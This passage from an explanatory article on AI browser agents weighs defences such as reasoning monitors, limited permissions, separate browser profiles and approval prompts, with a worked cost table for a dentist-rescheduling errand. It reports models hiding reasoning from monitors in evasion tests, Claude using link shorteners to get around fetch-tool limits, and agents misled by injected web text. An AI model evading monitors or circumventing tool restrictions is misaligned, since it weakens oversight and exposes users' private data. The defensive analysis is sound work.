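A developer can make the classifier less sensitive, but then it will miss more real problems. Classifiers that read a model's reasoning can also miss problems if the model hides that reasoning. In tests where the models were told to evade monitoring, OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, although the newer model still seemed to have trouble hiding the reasoning it needed for complex tasks.

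Limited permissions protect the user even when the model makes a bad decision. If an agent can read the patient's calendar but can't change it, misleading text can't make it delete an entry. Similarly, an Anthropic tool for opening web pages can't open addresses that the model has made up. Willison considers this the most protective of the tool's restrictions because it blocks a common way of sending private data to an outsider.

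Such limits have to work against the agent as well as the outsider. Claude has used link-shortening services to get around limits in its fetch tool, which shows that even a restriction that seems simple can leave a gap. Limits also make an agent less useful. One that can open only a few approved websites can't compare prices across the web, and one that can't send email can't finish the dentist errand.

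Users can limit an agent's access themselves by giving it a separate browser profile. Each profile keeps its own logins, so a patient could sign in only to the clinic and her email in the agent's profile. A misled agent would then have no open session at her bank. The profile takes a few minutes to set up and requires some repeated logins.

It protects her less than it might seem, though, because email is one of the accounts she most needs to protect. Inboxes hold private messages, and many websites send password resets there. A second email address with an empty inbox would be safer, since the agent only has to send Sam one message. Sam would need to know that the address belongs to the patient.

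### How often should the agent ask?

The remaining defense is for the agent to ask the user before it does something important, such as buying a product or sending a message. This can stop any of the three kinds of harm, as long as the user notices what is wrong. Allen Cypher had already built a mode like this into Eager.

The cost depends on how often the agent asks. Take the earlier figures for the dentist errand: four minutes by hand, 1.5 minutes to describe and check, an 89% success rate, and ten minutes to repair a failure that the user discovers too late. If she catches the failure when the agent asks for approval, she does the errand herself in four. Each approval takes her 20 seconds, including the time to turn back to the screen and read the request. If careful approval catches every failure, the averages are:

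| When the agent asks | Approvals | Average time | Compared with doing it by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 2.6 minutes | Saves 1.4 |
| Before "Confirm change" and "Send" | 2 | 2.6 minutes | Saves 1.4 |
| Before every action | 12 | 5.9 minutes | Loses 1.9 |

Two well-placed approvals take about as much time as they save on repairs. If the agent asks before every action, the approvals alone take four minutes, as long as the errand itself.

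Never asking looks as good as asking twice only because the averages leave out rare disasters. Suppose the agent sends private messages to a stranger in one errand out of 10,000, and dealing with the consequences takes 100 hours. That adds 0.6 minutes to the average errand and removes almost half the saving. The patient would also probably mind the leak more than the lost time.

People also stop reading approval requests when they get too many. If a receptionist gave an agent 40 appointment changes a day and it asked before every action, she would get 480 requests. Reviewing them carefully would take two hours and 40 minutes. At two seconds each, she could finish in 16 minutes, but she would catch very little. Only four or five of the day's changes would go wrong, so she would need to refuse about one request in 100. If the agent asked only twice per change, she would need to refuse about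 one in 18, which would give her more reason to read them carefully.

It is hard to decide which actions should require the user's approval. A fixed rule in the harness is predictable, but it covers only the cases its author thought of. A rule that required approval for purchases and emails might have missed the Philadelphia tip, which went through an ordinary web form. The alternative is to let the model decide when to ask. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra makes sensible assumptions about minor matters when the user doesn't reply, and waits for an answer on consequential ones. This works for cases that no rule covers, but it relies on the judgment of the same model that may have misunderstood the page or followed an outsider's instruction. A fixed rule is safer for plainly serious actions, such as payments.

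If a misled agent writes the summary in the request, the patient might read "Send Sam the new time" while the message on the screen is addressed to someone else. The harness should therefore copy the recipient and text into the request from the message itself.

Websites could reduce the need for approvals by making more actions reversible. Some email services already let people cancel a message for a few seconds after pressing "Send". If the clinic held the old appointment for an hour after a change, the patient could let the agent finish without interruption and still get her Tuesday slot back.
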